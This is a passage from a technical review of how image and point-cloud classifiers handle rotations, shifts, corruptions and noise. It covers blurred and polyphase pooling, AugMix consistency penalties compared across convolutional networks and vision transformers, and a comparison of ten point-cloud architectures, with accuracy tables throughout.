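Voting at test time gives similar evidence. The network classifies several copies of the picture, each rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted slightly, and returns the most common label. This raised the clean accuracy of the randomly augmented networks from 90.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.0% to 72.4% on ImageNet. Averaging over several copies often improves accuracy anyway, so the networks' unfamiliarity with clean pictures may not explain the whole gain. Voting lowered the clean accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, trained without rotated pictures, from 92.6% to 80.4%.

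### Comparison with a rotation-equivariant network

The quarter-turn and mirror symmetry of G-ResNet44, the 44-layer network mentioned earlier, did not protect it against small rotations. But the symmetry did greatly reduce the loss of clean accuracy from training on them. When Yang and colleagues added random rotations to the network's training on CIFAR-10, its worst-case accuracy rose from 16.9% to 71.6% and its clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, to 93.1%.

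Yang and colleagues conclude that penalised training of a standard network matches or outperforms equivariant architectures. This is right for worst-case accuracy, where ResNet-32 with random augmentation and a KL penalty reached 73.2% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it beat G-ResNet44 on both worst-case and clean accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, G-ResNet44 was 3.6 points more accurate on clean images, so someone who needs both kinds of accuracy might well prefer it. Its extra layers may explain some of that lead. Yang and colleagues left adding a penalty to an equivariant network to future work.

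They also tried a form of canonicalization, in which one network estimates the rotation and shift and another classifies the corrected picture. When they corrected the finished picture, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43%. It was 84%, the highest in the study, when they instead subtracted the estimate from the true rotation before drawing the picture, but that is impossible with a photograph that is already tilted.

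### How downsampling breaks shift invariance

Convolutional layers are already equivariant to shifts, but most networks also shrink their feature maps by keeping only every second value, and this *downsampling* breaks the symmetry. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with max-pooling, which replaces each pair of neighbouring values with the larger one:

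(0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) → (0, 1, 0, 1)

Shift the input by one place, so that it wraps around at the ends, and the result is completely different:

(0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) → (1, 1, 1, 1)

Max pooling has two steps. The first takes the larger value of each overlapping pair of neighbours, so the repeating pattern (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). If the input shifts, the output of this step shifts by the same amount. The second step keeps every other value, and which values it keeps depends on the pattern's position. After one round of pooling, only shifts by an even number of pixels are guaranteed to move the output without otherwise changing it. After five rounds, as in the VGG network that Zhang examined, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are.

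Signal engineers solve this problem by blurring the signal before they discard samples. Zhang's method, *blurred pooling*, averages each value with its neighbours between the two steps. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the two results become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which are much closer to each other.

Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose with blurring in all 27 combinations of nine networks and three blur filters, by between 0.03 and 1.95 points, although one would expect the loss of detail to lower it. The strongest filter raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0% and its *consistency*, the share of pictures that get the same label after two different shifts, from 89.2% to 91.3%. Zhang compared newly trained networks with published ones, so small differences in training could have affected the results, but they are unlikely to explain a gain in all 27 cases.

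Zhang suggests that the blur acts like built-in augmentation. The CIFAR-10 results partly support this. When a VGG network trained without random shifts, the widest filter raised clean accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. When the network trained with them, the same filter lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 93.2%, while consistency still rose from 96.6% to 98.8%. The augmentation effect can't fully explain the ImageNet gains, because standard ImageNet training already includes random crops. Less distorted downsampling may also help directly.

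Zhang also let training adjust the blur weights. Accuracy did not drop, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for one filter, because the classification loss doesn't directly reward consistency.

### Exact shift invariance

Blurring gives only approximate invariance. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, trace the remaining error to ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Both blurred lists above add up to 3. If the next layer subtracts 0.6 from each value and applies ReLU, they become (0, 0.4, 0, 0.4) and (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), with sums of 0.8 and 0.6. The average over positions that usually ends a network would now differ between the two shifts. The problem is worse on atypical images, for which *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports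 that a one-pixel shift can still change the label up to 20% of the time in networks with blurring.

Chaman and Dokmanić's remedy, *adaptive polyphase sampling*, chooses which values to keep based on the values themselves. In the example, the network compares (0, 1, 0, 1) with (1, 1, 1, 1) and keeps the list with the larger sum of squares, (1, 1, 1, 1), wherever the pattern starts. This is canonicalization inside a layer, and it makes consistency 100% even before training.

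The same idea works for vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and relate the patches to one another. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) therefore chooses where the patch grid starts based on the picture, and also redesigns the attention, patch-merging and position-encoding steps. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) applies a similar polyphase method to two other families of transformer.

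Polyphase methods guarantee invariance only to shifts by whole pixels, but real cameras also move by fractions of a pixel. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends the guarantee to fractional shifts by filtering out fine detail before each downsampling step and replacing the usual activations with polynomials. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) adapted this approach to a transformer called XCiT. XCiT's attention layers multiply features and add the products over all positions, so a shift reorders the terms without changing the sum. Polynomial activations hurt accuracy badly in this model, so they kept the usual activation and accepted a consistency slightly below 100%.

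The effect of all these changes on clean accuracy is small but not always positive:

| Method | Network and dataset | Clean, before → after | Consistency, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pooling | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.2% → 77.0% | 89.2% → 91.3% |
| Polyphase sampling | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 64.9% → 67.1% | 80.4% → 100% |
| Polyphase sampling | XCiT-Nano, ImageNet | 70.4% → 68.4% | 83.7% → 100% |
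| Polyphase sampling | XCiT-Small, ImageNet | 82.0% → 81.3% | 91.4% → 100% |
| Alias-free layers | XCiT-Nano, ImageNet | 70.4% → 70.5% | 83.7% → 99.2% |
| Alias-free layers | XCiT-Small, ImageNet | 82.0% → 81.8% | 91.4% → 99.5% |

The 2.2-point gain for ResNet-18 overstates the benefit of polyphase sampling, because neither version had trained on shifted pictures. On CIFAR-10, polyphase sampling raised the same network's clean accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%, but training the original network on random shifts raised it to 94.2%. Polyphase sampling's guarantee of consistency under shifts mattered more on unfamiliar pictures. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the test images upside down, the augmented network's consistency fell from 97.8% to 84.9%, while the polyphase network's stayed at 100%.

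The alias-free version of XCiT-Small loses 0.2 points of clean accuracy but raises worst-case accuracy over half-pixel shifts from 71.3% to 81.1%, compared with 78.2% for polyphase sampling. The alias-free layers need more computation, and Michaeli and Soudry trained them with a smaller batch size because that worked slightly better.

### Shifts that move part of the scene out of view

Apart from the ResNet-50 row, the consistency figures in the table are for *circular* shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge of the picture reappear at the opposite edge. The exact guarantees don't cover what happens when a real camera turns, because part of the scene leaves the picture and something new enters. With ordinary padding and shifted crops, Chaman and Dokmanić's polyphase ResNet-18 had 95.1% consistency on CIFAR-10, the same as with strong blurring.

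Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested realistic shifts by moving a crop window across 1,000 larger ImageNet photographs, chosen so that the object stayed in view. Their models included DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images, and OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion pictures with captions. They counted how often the label survived every possible shift of up to a given size:

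| Model | Clean accuracy | Same label, shifts up to 1 pixel | Same label, shifts up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 78.3% | 89.8% | 75.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 83.5% | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt-Tiny | 74.9% | 97.3% | 87.7% |

Better models change their labels less often, but even DINOv2 changed its label on about one photograph in fifteen when the crop moved by one pixel. The alias-free network kept its labels most often, although its guarantee of shift invariance doesn't apply to this test. It was also 3.4 points less accurate than the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny, though that gap is uncertain because the sample had only 1,000 pictures.

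The models' features are less stable than their predicted labels. Shifman and Weiss used each model's features to find the picture most similar to a given photograph among 1,300 of the same class. A one-pixel shift could change which picture was chosen for 38% of photographs with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. This test is severe because several pictures of the same class may be almost equally similar, but the instability matters to anyone who uses such features to search for images.

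Their own remedy needs no retraining. A fixed scoring rule rates every smaller crop of the picture, and the network sees only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, most of the same crops are still available, so the winner usually stays the same. For an n × n picture, k × k crops and shifts of up to Δ pixels, if the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it survives every shift is at least

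((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is (83/87)², or 91%. The measured figures were higher, because a good network often gives neighbouring crops the same label anyway. DINOv2's label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 98.7% of photographs, up from 93.5%.

Smaller crops make the choice more stable but show the network less of the scene. Shifman and Weiss describe the loss of clean accuracy as about 1%, but in their results it was 1.5 to 1.7 points for DINOv2 and about 5 for both ConvNeXt networks.

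### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels and asked the same question each time. With GPT-4o, at least one shift changed the answer for 19% of pictures, and a single shift changed it about 8% of the time. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 17% and about 7%. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees in either direction changed at least one answer for about 15% of pictures, although some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depend on orientation.

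These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because the questions came from NaturalBench, a benchmark of simple-looking questions that such models tend to get wrong, and both models are now several generations old. But some answers changed by a wide margin. In one example, a two-pixel shift changed the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, and its probability for "yes" swung widely from one shift to the next. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that answers that stayed the same under all the image changes were much more likely to be correct, so testing a few shifted copies of an image can help flag unreliable answers without retraining the model.

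## Do consistency penalties act alike on convolutional networks and vision transformers?

The evidence for a difference is weak. In the one direct comparison, a penalty on inconsistent answers raised the clean accuracy of a small vision transformer with every augmentation, but raised a convolutional network's clean accuracy with some augmentations and lowered it with others. However, adding the penalty also changed the batch size and the images the network learned to classify. In a better-controlled experiment, a penalty raised the clean accuracy of every convolutional network tested.

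### How AugMix alters pictures

Much of this work builds on AugMix and its three-view penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues make each altered view by running the photograph through three chains of random operations and blending the results with the original. The operations include rotating the picture, shifting it and reducing its number of colours, each with a random strength.

Suppose the weights of the chains are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original makes up 40% of the final blend. The three altered copies then make up 30%, 18% and 12%. Several operations in a row can make a photograph unrecognisable, but blending usually keeps the object visible. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out noise, blur, contrast and brightness changes, and any other operation that resembles an ImageNet-C corruption, so the test corruptions are new to the network.

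### Results on convolutional networks

On ImageNet, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's errors on both clean and corrupted photographs:

| Training method | Clean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 80.6 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 72.7 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 |
| Stylised images | 27.2% | 73.3 |
| AugMix + stylised images | 25.2% | 64.9 |

AutoAugment, an augmentation recipe found by automatic search, used the same longer training as AugMix but no consistency penalty. It raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for AugMix, so longer training and stronger augmentation can probably explain most of AugMix's gain. AugMix has a clearer advantage on corrupted photographs.

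Stylised images are training photographs redrawn in the style of other pictures, usually paintings, which keeps the shapes of objects but changes their textures. Adding them raised clean error by 3.3 points without AugMix and 2.8 with it. They lowered mean corruption error by 7.3 without AugMix and 3.5 with it. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), style augmentation reduced clean accuracy far more, by 15 points on ImageNet and 26 on CIFAR-100, though it raised it slightly on CIFAR-10.

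However, stylised images do not always reduce clean accuracy. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) added computer-generated images to the training data and stylised some of them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on both clean and corrupted images peaked when they stylised about 40 to 50% of the generated images.

On CIFAR-10, AugMix at least halved the corrupted error of four convolutional networks and lowered the clean error of three:

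| Network | Clean error, ordinary → AugMix | CIFAR-10-C error, ordinary → AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 6.1% → 6.5% | 30.8% → 15.0% |
| DenseNet | 5.8% → 4.9% | 30.7% → 12.7% |
| WideResNet | 5.2% → 4.9% | 26.9% → 11.2% |
| ResNeXt | 4.3% → 4.2% | 27.5% → 10.9% |

The penalty probably did not raise AllConvNet's clean error. The error also rose, to between 6.3% and 6.6%, when the network was trained with three other strong augmentations and no penalty.

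Later experiments have not always reproduced the gain in clean accuracy. *Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) and *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) retrained AugMix as a baseline. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for ResNet-50.

| Source | Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary → AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.7% → 76.8% |
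| Yang, Shi and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.7% → 76.2% |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8% → 68.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 78.9% → 79.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.3% → 75.3% |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.0% → 78.2% |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | ResNeXt-29, CIFAR-100 | 80.0% → 78.6% |

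Kim and colleagues trained with both methods for 100 epochs on ImageNet, so the gain does not come from extra epochs, although AugMix runs the network on three pictures for every one in ordinary training. Two of the three drops in clean accuracy were in 18-layer networks, which would fit the idea that networks with limited capacity give up some clean accuracy to handle the altered pictures. But of the three networks that Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, only the largest, ResNeXt-29, lost clean accuracy. Even among convolutional networks, then, AugMix sometimes raises clean accuracy and sometimes lowers it.

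### How much the penalty contributes

AugMix combines new training pictures with a penalty, and Hendrycks and colleagues tried to separate the two with a WideResNet:

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain + penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Blended chains + penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

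On CIFAR-10-C, training on the blended images alone gave 13.8 points of the 15.7-point improvement, and the penalty added the other 1.9. On CIFAR-100-C, the penalty added 3.9 points of the 17.4-point improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report clean error for these versions, so the comparison does not show how the penalty affects clean accuracy.

In the full method, the altered pictures affect training only through the penalty. A version without the penalty must apply the classification loss to them instead, or they would have no effect. The comparison therefore both removes the penalty and adds a classification loss on the altered pictures.

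Botev and colleagues avoided this problem, because in the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier they kept the classification loss on every version of a picture when they added their penalty. They did the same on ImageNet, with eight versions of each picture. All three networks are convolutional, and all three gained clean accuracy:

| Network and dataset | One version | Several versions | Several versions + penalty |
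|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.1% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| NF-ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78.2% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| NFNet-F0, ImageNet | 80.3% | 81.3% | 81.9% |

The ImageNet figures come from one run each, but the CIFAR-100 figures are averages over five runs, and the gain there is many times the variation between runs. That gain was about the same for wider and deeper WideResNets. The nuisances were mostly random crops and flips. Ordinary test photographs vary in the same ways, so learning to ignore these changes should help. NFNet-F0 also trained on rotations, shears and colour changes, and it still gained 0.6 points from the penalty. Botev and colleagues did not test on corrupted pictures.

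*AugMax* gives both kinds of accuracy at different penalty weights. The method works like AugMix, except that it searches for the blending weights that give the highest loss. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Penalty weight λ | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.90% | 88.89% |
| 10 | 95.68% | 90.67% |
| 15 | 95.88% | 90.30% |

A stronger penalty improved corrupted accuracy by up to 1.8 points and barely changed clean accuracy. Clean accuracy dipped slightly at λ = 10 but was higher again at 15, so the dip is probably chance. The full effect of the penalty is unknown because there was no run with λ = 0.

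A penalty may also be unnecessary if the training pictures are good enough. Puzzle Mix joins parts of two training pictures, keeping the regions that matter most to the network's predictions, and mixes their labels in proportion. Kim and colleagues applied it to pairs of AugMix pictures without a penalty, using a WideResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Training method | Clean error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
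| Ordinary | 21.1% | 49.1% |
| AugMix with penalty | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| Puzzle Mix | 16.0% | 42.5% |
| Puzzle Mix on AugMix pictures, no penalty | 16.5% | 29.9% |

The last method beat AugMix on both measures and needed two passes through the network per picture instead of AugMix's three. But Puzzle Mix alone had already lowered clean error by five points, so this result does not show that the penalty was useless. Kim and colleagues would have needed to combine Puzzle Mix, AugMix pictures and the penalty in one run to find out whether the penalty still adds anything.

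### A direct comparison with a vision transformer

Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, trained two networks of similar size on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 (about 25 million weights) and the vision transformer ViT-Small (about 22 million). They trained each network from scratch for 100 epochs with one of several augmentations, including random crops, colour changes, AugMix and a stronger recipe called RandAugment. They also introduced StyleAug, which gives each photograph the style of another in the same batch and blends the result about equally with the original.

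Adding AugMix's consistency penalty, at λ = 12, raised ViT-Small's clean accuracy with every augmentation, and raised its accuracy on corrupted images by close to five points in many cases. For ResNet-50, the penalty raised both kinds of accuracy with some augmentations and lowered them with others. StyleAug gave ViT-Small its highest clean and corrupted accuracy, while RandAugment and AugMix worked best for ResNet-50.

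Transformers seem to benefit from a consistency penalty more reliably than convolutional networks do. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts by design, whereas a transformer has to learn more of this from data, so it may gain more from a penalty that specifies which images should get the same prediction.

However, the penalised networks also had about 2.6 times as many weight updates as those trained without the penalty. The penalty needs three versions of each picture, which take up more memory, so Umakantha and colleagues reduced the number of different pictures per training step from 512 to 200 for ResNet-50 and from 400 to 150 for ViT-Small, while keeping the number of epochs fixed. The extra updates may have helped the transformer more than the ResNet, since transformers usually need more training and ViT-Small was still less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs after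 100 epochs.

Adding the penalty also changed the classification loss, which was computed on altered pictures without the penalty but only on the originals with it, as in AugMix. Some of the gain in clean accuracy could therefore come from training on pictures more like those in the clean test set. That should help most where the augmentation is harsh, but the transformer also gained with mild ones such as random crops, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

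Both changes affected both networks, so they alone do not explain why the results differed, but they make it impossible to say how much of either result came from the penalty. In their experiment, Botev and colleagues held the number of versions and the classification loss fixed, and the convolutional networks gained consistently. Umakantha and colleagues also took their value of λ from AugMix, where Hendrycks and colleagues had used it on convolutional networks, and a different value might have suited each network better.

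Another possible cause is *batch normalisation*, which rescales each feature by its mean and variance over the current batch. ResNet-50 uses it and ViT-Small does not, so mixing original and altered pictures in one batch could disturb only the ResNet. The networks in Botev and colleagues' main experiments do not use it either, which would fit their more consistent gains. *AugMax* provides a partial test, in which Wang, Xiao and colleagues gave a WideResNet separate batch normalisation for original and AugMix pictures. Its accuracy changed from 89.0% to 89.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 64.6% to 64.1% on CIFAR-100-C, which suggests that batch normalisation matters little for accuracy on corrupted pictures, at least with AugMix.

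The penalty's effect also differed less between the two networks when Umakantha and colleagues reused the networks' features for other tasks. They froze each network and trained only a new final layer, once to recognise cat and dog breeds and once to classify satellite images. In both tasks, the penalty generally improved both the ResNet and the transformer.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of the two kinds of network show that the training recipe strongly affects robustness. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that early claims about the robustness of transformers often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually increasing shifts, the convolutional network ConvNeXt was more robust than a standard vision transformer of similar size. It was less robust than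 DeiT3, a transformer with a newer training recipe, despite its higher clean accuracy. A difference between a ResNet and a transformer after 100 epochs may also depend as much on the recipe as on the architecture.

*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) applies a consistency penalty to a trained convolutional network. The penalty uses *class activation maps*, which show how strongly each region of a picture supports a given class. AR2 penalises the network when its maps for the clean and corrupted versions of a picture differ from the original network's map for the clean version. Training with this penalty alternates with ordinary training on clean and corrupted pictures.

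On ImageNet, AR2 lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.4 to 54.0. Zhang and colleagues trained 15 networks, one for each corruption, and tested each on the corruption it had trained on. Clean error was 23.9% before and ranged from 23.8% to 24.5% across the 15 networks afterwards. The corruption score is not comparable with AugMix's, which comes from one network trained on none of the corruptions. Still, the clean errors show that a convolutional network can learn to handle a corruption with little loss of clean accuracy.

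Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on the same corruptions without the penalty on the maps. On CIFAR-10, these networks had a clean error of 9.2% and a mean corruption error of 82.0, compared with at most 7.5% and 30.4 for AR2. The penalty thus appears to help on both measures, but the baseline is suspiciously weak. Training on Gaussian noise lowered the corruption error on that noise only from 186 to 166, a much smaller drop than one would expect.

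*Suppress and Diversify* rewards consistency without adding a penalty to the loss. Between epochs, the method finds the filters whose responses change least when a picture is corrupted, keeps the most stable half of them, and replaces the others with flipped or rearranged copies of that half. This lowered mean corruption error in every convolutional network in the table below, but its effect on clean accuracy varied:

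| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Mean corruption error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 73.9% → 75.9% | 81.6 → 79.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4% → 71.6% | 86.2 → 84.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% → 74.5% | 76.7 → 72.4 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 78.3% → 76.3% | 71.7 → 68.5 |

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, come closest to repeating the comparison between convolutional networks and transformers. Their penalty acts on the evidence behind a prediction. For each training picture, a search finds a small set of regions that is enough for the network to recognise the object. They then flip or otherwise transform the picture and penalise the network if the matching regions are no longer the most useful ones. They applied this to a larger vision transformer, ViT-B, and to two convolutional networks, all already trained on ImageNet:

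| Network | Clean accuracy, without → with penalty | Performance under shift, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 82.15% → 82.58% | Mean corruption error 42.0 → 38.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.34% → 80.22% | Accuracy on transformed pictures 73.5% → 74.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.75% → 83.45% | Accuracy on transformed pictures 78.1% → 78.4% |

The ViT-B row compares the penalty with ordinary further training on ImageNet. As in the older study, clean accuracy rises for the transformer and falls slightly for the convolutional networks. But the differences are all below half a point, and another training run might reverse them. The results on shifted images also cannot show whether the penalty acts alike on both architectures, because Jiao and colleagues tested the convolutional networks on crops, rotations and other geometric changes, and report corruption errors only for the transformer.

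The transformer's gain also depended on the dataset. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the categories, the same penalty lowered ViT-B's clean accuracy by 0.28 points and the larger ViT-L's by 0.27. Other penalties on explanations did not reliably help transformers either. Jiao and colleagues tried six on ViT-B with the full ImageNet. Compared with ordinary further training, two slightly raised clean accuracy, while the other four lowered it by 2.3 to 5.0 points and also made the network worse on corrupted pictures.

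## What did a comparison of ten point-cloud architectures find?

Training against rotation, noise and hidden surfaces barely changed clean accuracy in nine of the ten architectures but greatly reduced it in the tenth. Chowdhury and colleagues trained networks with and without built-in rotation invariance on the same data, using the same recipe, and repeated the main runs with three random seeds. Their results are therefore easier to interpret than figures collected from separate papers.

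### Three families of network

Each point cloud in the comparison has 1,024 points, scaled to fit inside a sphere of radius 1.

Five of the networks are standard architectures that read the coordinates directly: PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PointMLP and PointTransformer. Rotating an object changes the coordinates of nearly every point, so these networks have to learn about rotation from their training data.

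Three of the ten architectures are *rotation-invariant* networks, which replace the coordinates with distances and angles. They measure the angles from a reference direction at each point. *RIConv++* (Zhang, Hua and Yeung, 2022) uses the direction in which the neighbouring points spread out least, which on a flat patch is roughly perpendicular to the surface. This direction turns with the object, so angles measured from it stay the same. Its predecessor, RIConv, uses the line between a point and the centre of its neighbours. *RISurConv* (Zhang, Yang and Xiang, 2024) describes two small triangles around each neighbour by one distance and 13 angles.

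The remaining two, VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN, are equivariant versions of standard networks, built with the method of *Vector Neurons* (2021). Each unit holds a three-dimensional vector instead of a single number. If V is the list of vectors entering a layer, W the layer's weights and R a rotation, then

W(VR) = (WV)R

so rotating the object rotates every feature in the same way. The usual ReLU would break this rule because it treats the coordinate axes as special. The vector version removes the part of a vector that points against a direction computed from the features themselves, and that direction turns with the object. Near the end, the network takes inner products between these vectors. Rotation leaves inner products unchanged, as in Patel's fluid network, so the final answer is invariant.

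Published results on all 40 classes of ModelNet40 show the appeal of rotation-invariant designs. Zhang, Hua and Yeung list DGCNN's accuracy as 92.2% when training and test shapes are rotated only about the vertical axis. With the same training, DGCNN scores 20.6% on test shapes rotated in any direction, and training on all rotations raises that to 81.1%. RIConv++ scores 91.2% in all three cases.

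### Robust to rotation, fragile under noise

Chowdhury and colleagues trained each network separately on five datasets: the computer-designed shapes of ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, the products in ABO, and real scans from ScanObjectNN and S3DIS. Their main measure, *drift*, is how much the cosine similarity between an object's original and altered embeddings drops when a mild alteration becomes a harsh one.

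Under rotation, RIConv and the two equivariant networks had essentially no drift in any collection, and RIConv++ and RISurConv drifted by at most 0.026. For the standard networks, drift is a poor measure of rotation damage because it compares 80 degrees with 120 and misses damage before 80. PointNet's drift was even negative, at −0.21, for one axis on ModelNet40. Accuracy is easier to interpret, so the table gives the first training run's accuracy on 300 ModelNet40 test shapes. "Noise" means random displacements with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the last column is for networks trained with the penalty described below.

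| Network | Clean | Turned 120° | Noise | Noise, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.0% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| PointNet++ | 88.3% | 77.0% | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| DGCNN | 93.7% | 65.3% | 84.7% | 81.3% |
| PointMLP | 92.7% | 86.7% | 58.0% | 85.0% |
| PointTransformer | 92.0% | 79.3% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| RIConv | 90.3% | 90.3% | 43.7% | 82.3% |
| RIConv++ | 91.3% | 92.3% | 30.3% | 83.0% |
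| RISurConv | 87.3% | 86.3% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| VN-PointNet | 84.7% | 84.7% | 52.0% | 73.7% |
| VN-DGCNN | 85.7% | 85.7% | 69.7% | 71.7% |

Without the penalty, the three rotation-invariant networks were the least accurate under noise. They also ranked among the least robust by drift in four of the five collections. Their noise drift, averaged over all five, was between 0.61 and 0.71, compared with 0.39 and 0.48 for the equivariant networks and between 0.29 and 0.37 for four of the standard ones.

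The likely cause is that noise disturbs the reference directions. If 1,024 points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, neighbouring points lie about 0.11 apart. Most objects have less surface area, so their points are closer together. Noise of 0.05 then moves each point by a large fraction of that spacing, and a direction computed from a few neighbours can change a lot. Zhang, Hua and Yeung knew of this weakness in RIConv and designed a steadier axis for RIConv++. But their noise test compared RIConv++ only with other rotation-invariant networks, so it couldn't show how rotation-invariant networks compare with standard ones.

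Invariance alone can't explain the fragility to noise, because PointNet++ has none built in and its average noise drift was 0.64, within the range of the rotation-invariant family. Zhang, Yang and Xiang describe RISurConv's layout as similar to that of PointNet++, so some of the fragility may come from the shared layout. It is unclear what in the layout would cause it, since DGCNN also works with small neighbourhoods and withstood noise well.

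In Chowdhury and colleagues' canonicalization test, the standard networks' average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.7% on clean shapes and from 68.3% to 52.7% on noisy ones. They see the same sensitivity to noise in these results, but the gap between clean and noisy shapes shrank slightly. They had not retrained the networks on the new poses, which could explain most of both drops.

 

Adding noise to the training data raised RIConv++'s accuracy from 30.3% to 83.0% and RIConv's from 43.7% to 82.3%, close to the best standard networks (last column of the table). The same program generated the training and test noise, so this is a favourable test. The results still show that a network can be invariant to rotation and cope well with noise, and that most of the original weakness came from training on clean shapes.

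PointMLP's features contained some robustness to noise that its own classifier didn't use. Without the penalty, the network classified 58.0% of noisy shapes correctly, but a simple classifier fitted to its embeddings of clean training shapes reached 72.0%. With the penalty, the two scores were 85.0% and 88.0%.

### The penalty and its control

The penalty is the cosine penalty introduced earlier (λ = 0.5), which compares each shape with a rotated, a noisy and a partly hidden view. The partly hidden view leaves out the points that a camera in a random direction could not see. To save computation, only four of the 32 shapes in each training step get a partly hidden view. The classification loss uses only the main view of each shape.

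Any gain could come from the penalty or from the altered views alone. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore trained a control that used the altered views as ordinary augmentation, with the classification loss applied to every view. In each epoch, a penalised network trained on an average of 62.5 views of each shape: 20 main, 20 rotated, 20 noisy and 2.5 partly hidden. The control trained on the same mixture.

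The control uses the same number of views as training with the penalty, but removing the penalty also meant applying the classification loss to altered inputs, as in the AugMix experiments. At the same batch size, the control would also take about three times as many weight updates. No run combined the penalty with a classification loss on the altered views, so the best mixture of the two is unknown.

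### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy across the ten architectures averaged 90.3% for the baseline, 89.8% with augmentation and 90.3% with the penalty. The first three columns below come from the first training run, with 1,000 test shapes. The last two are averages over three runs, but the control was not run three times.

| Network | Baseline | Augmentation | Penalty | Baseline, three runs | Penalty, three runs |
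|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.9% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| PointNet++ | 89.0% | 88.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| DGCNN | 93.4% | 91.1% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| PointMLP | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 91.3% | 93.2% |
| PointTransformer | 93.1% | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| RIConv | 91.0% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 91.1% | 91.7% |
| RIConv++ | 90.1% | 94.9% | 93.8% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
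| RISurConv | 89.2% | 73.2% | 75.3% | 89.6% | 72.4% |
| VN-PointNet | 87.7% | 89.7% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| VN-DGCNN | 87.4% | 90.7% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 89.1% |

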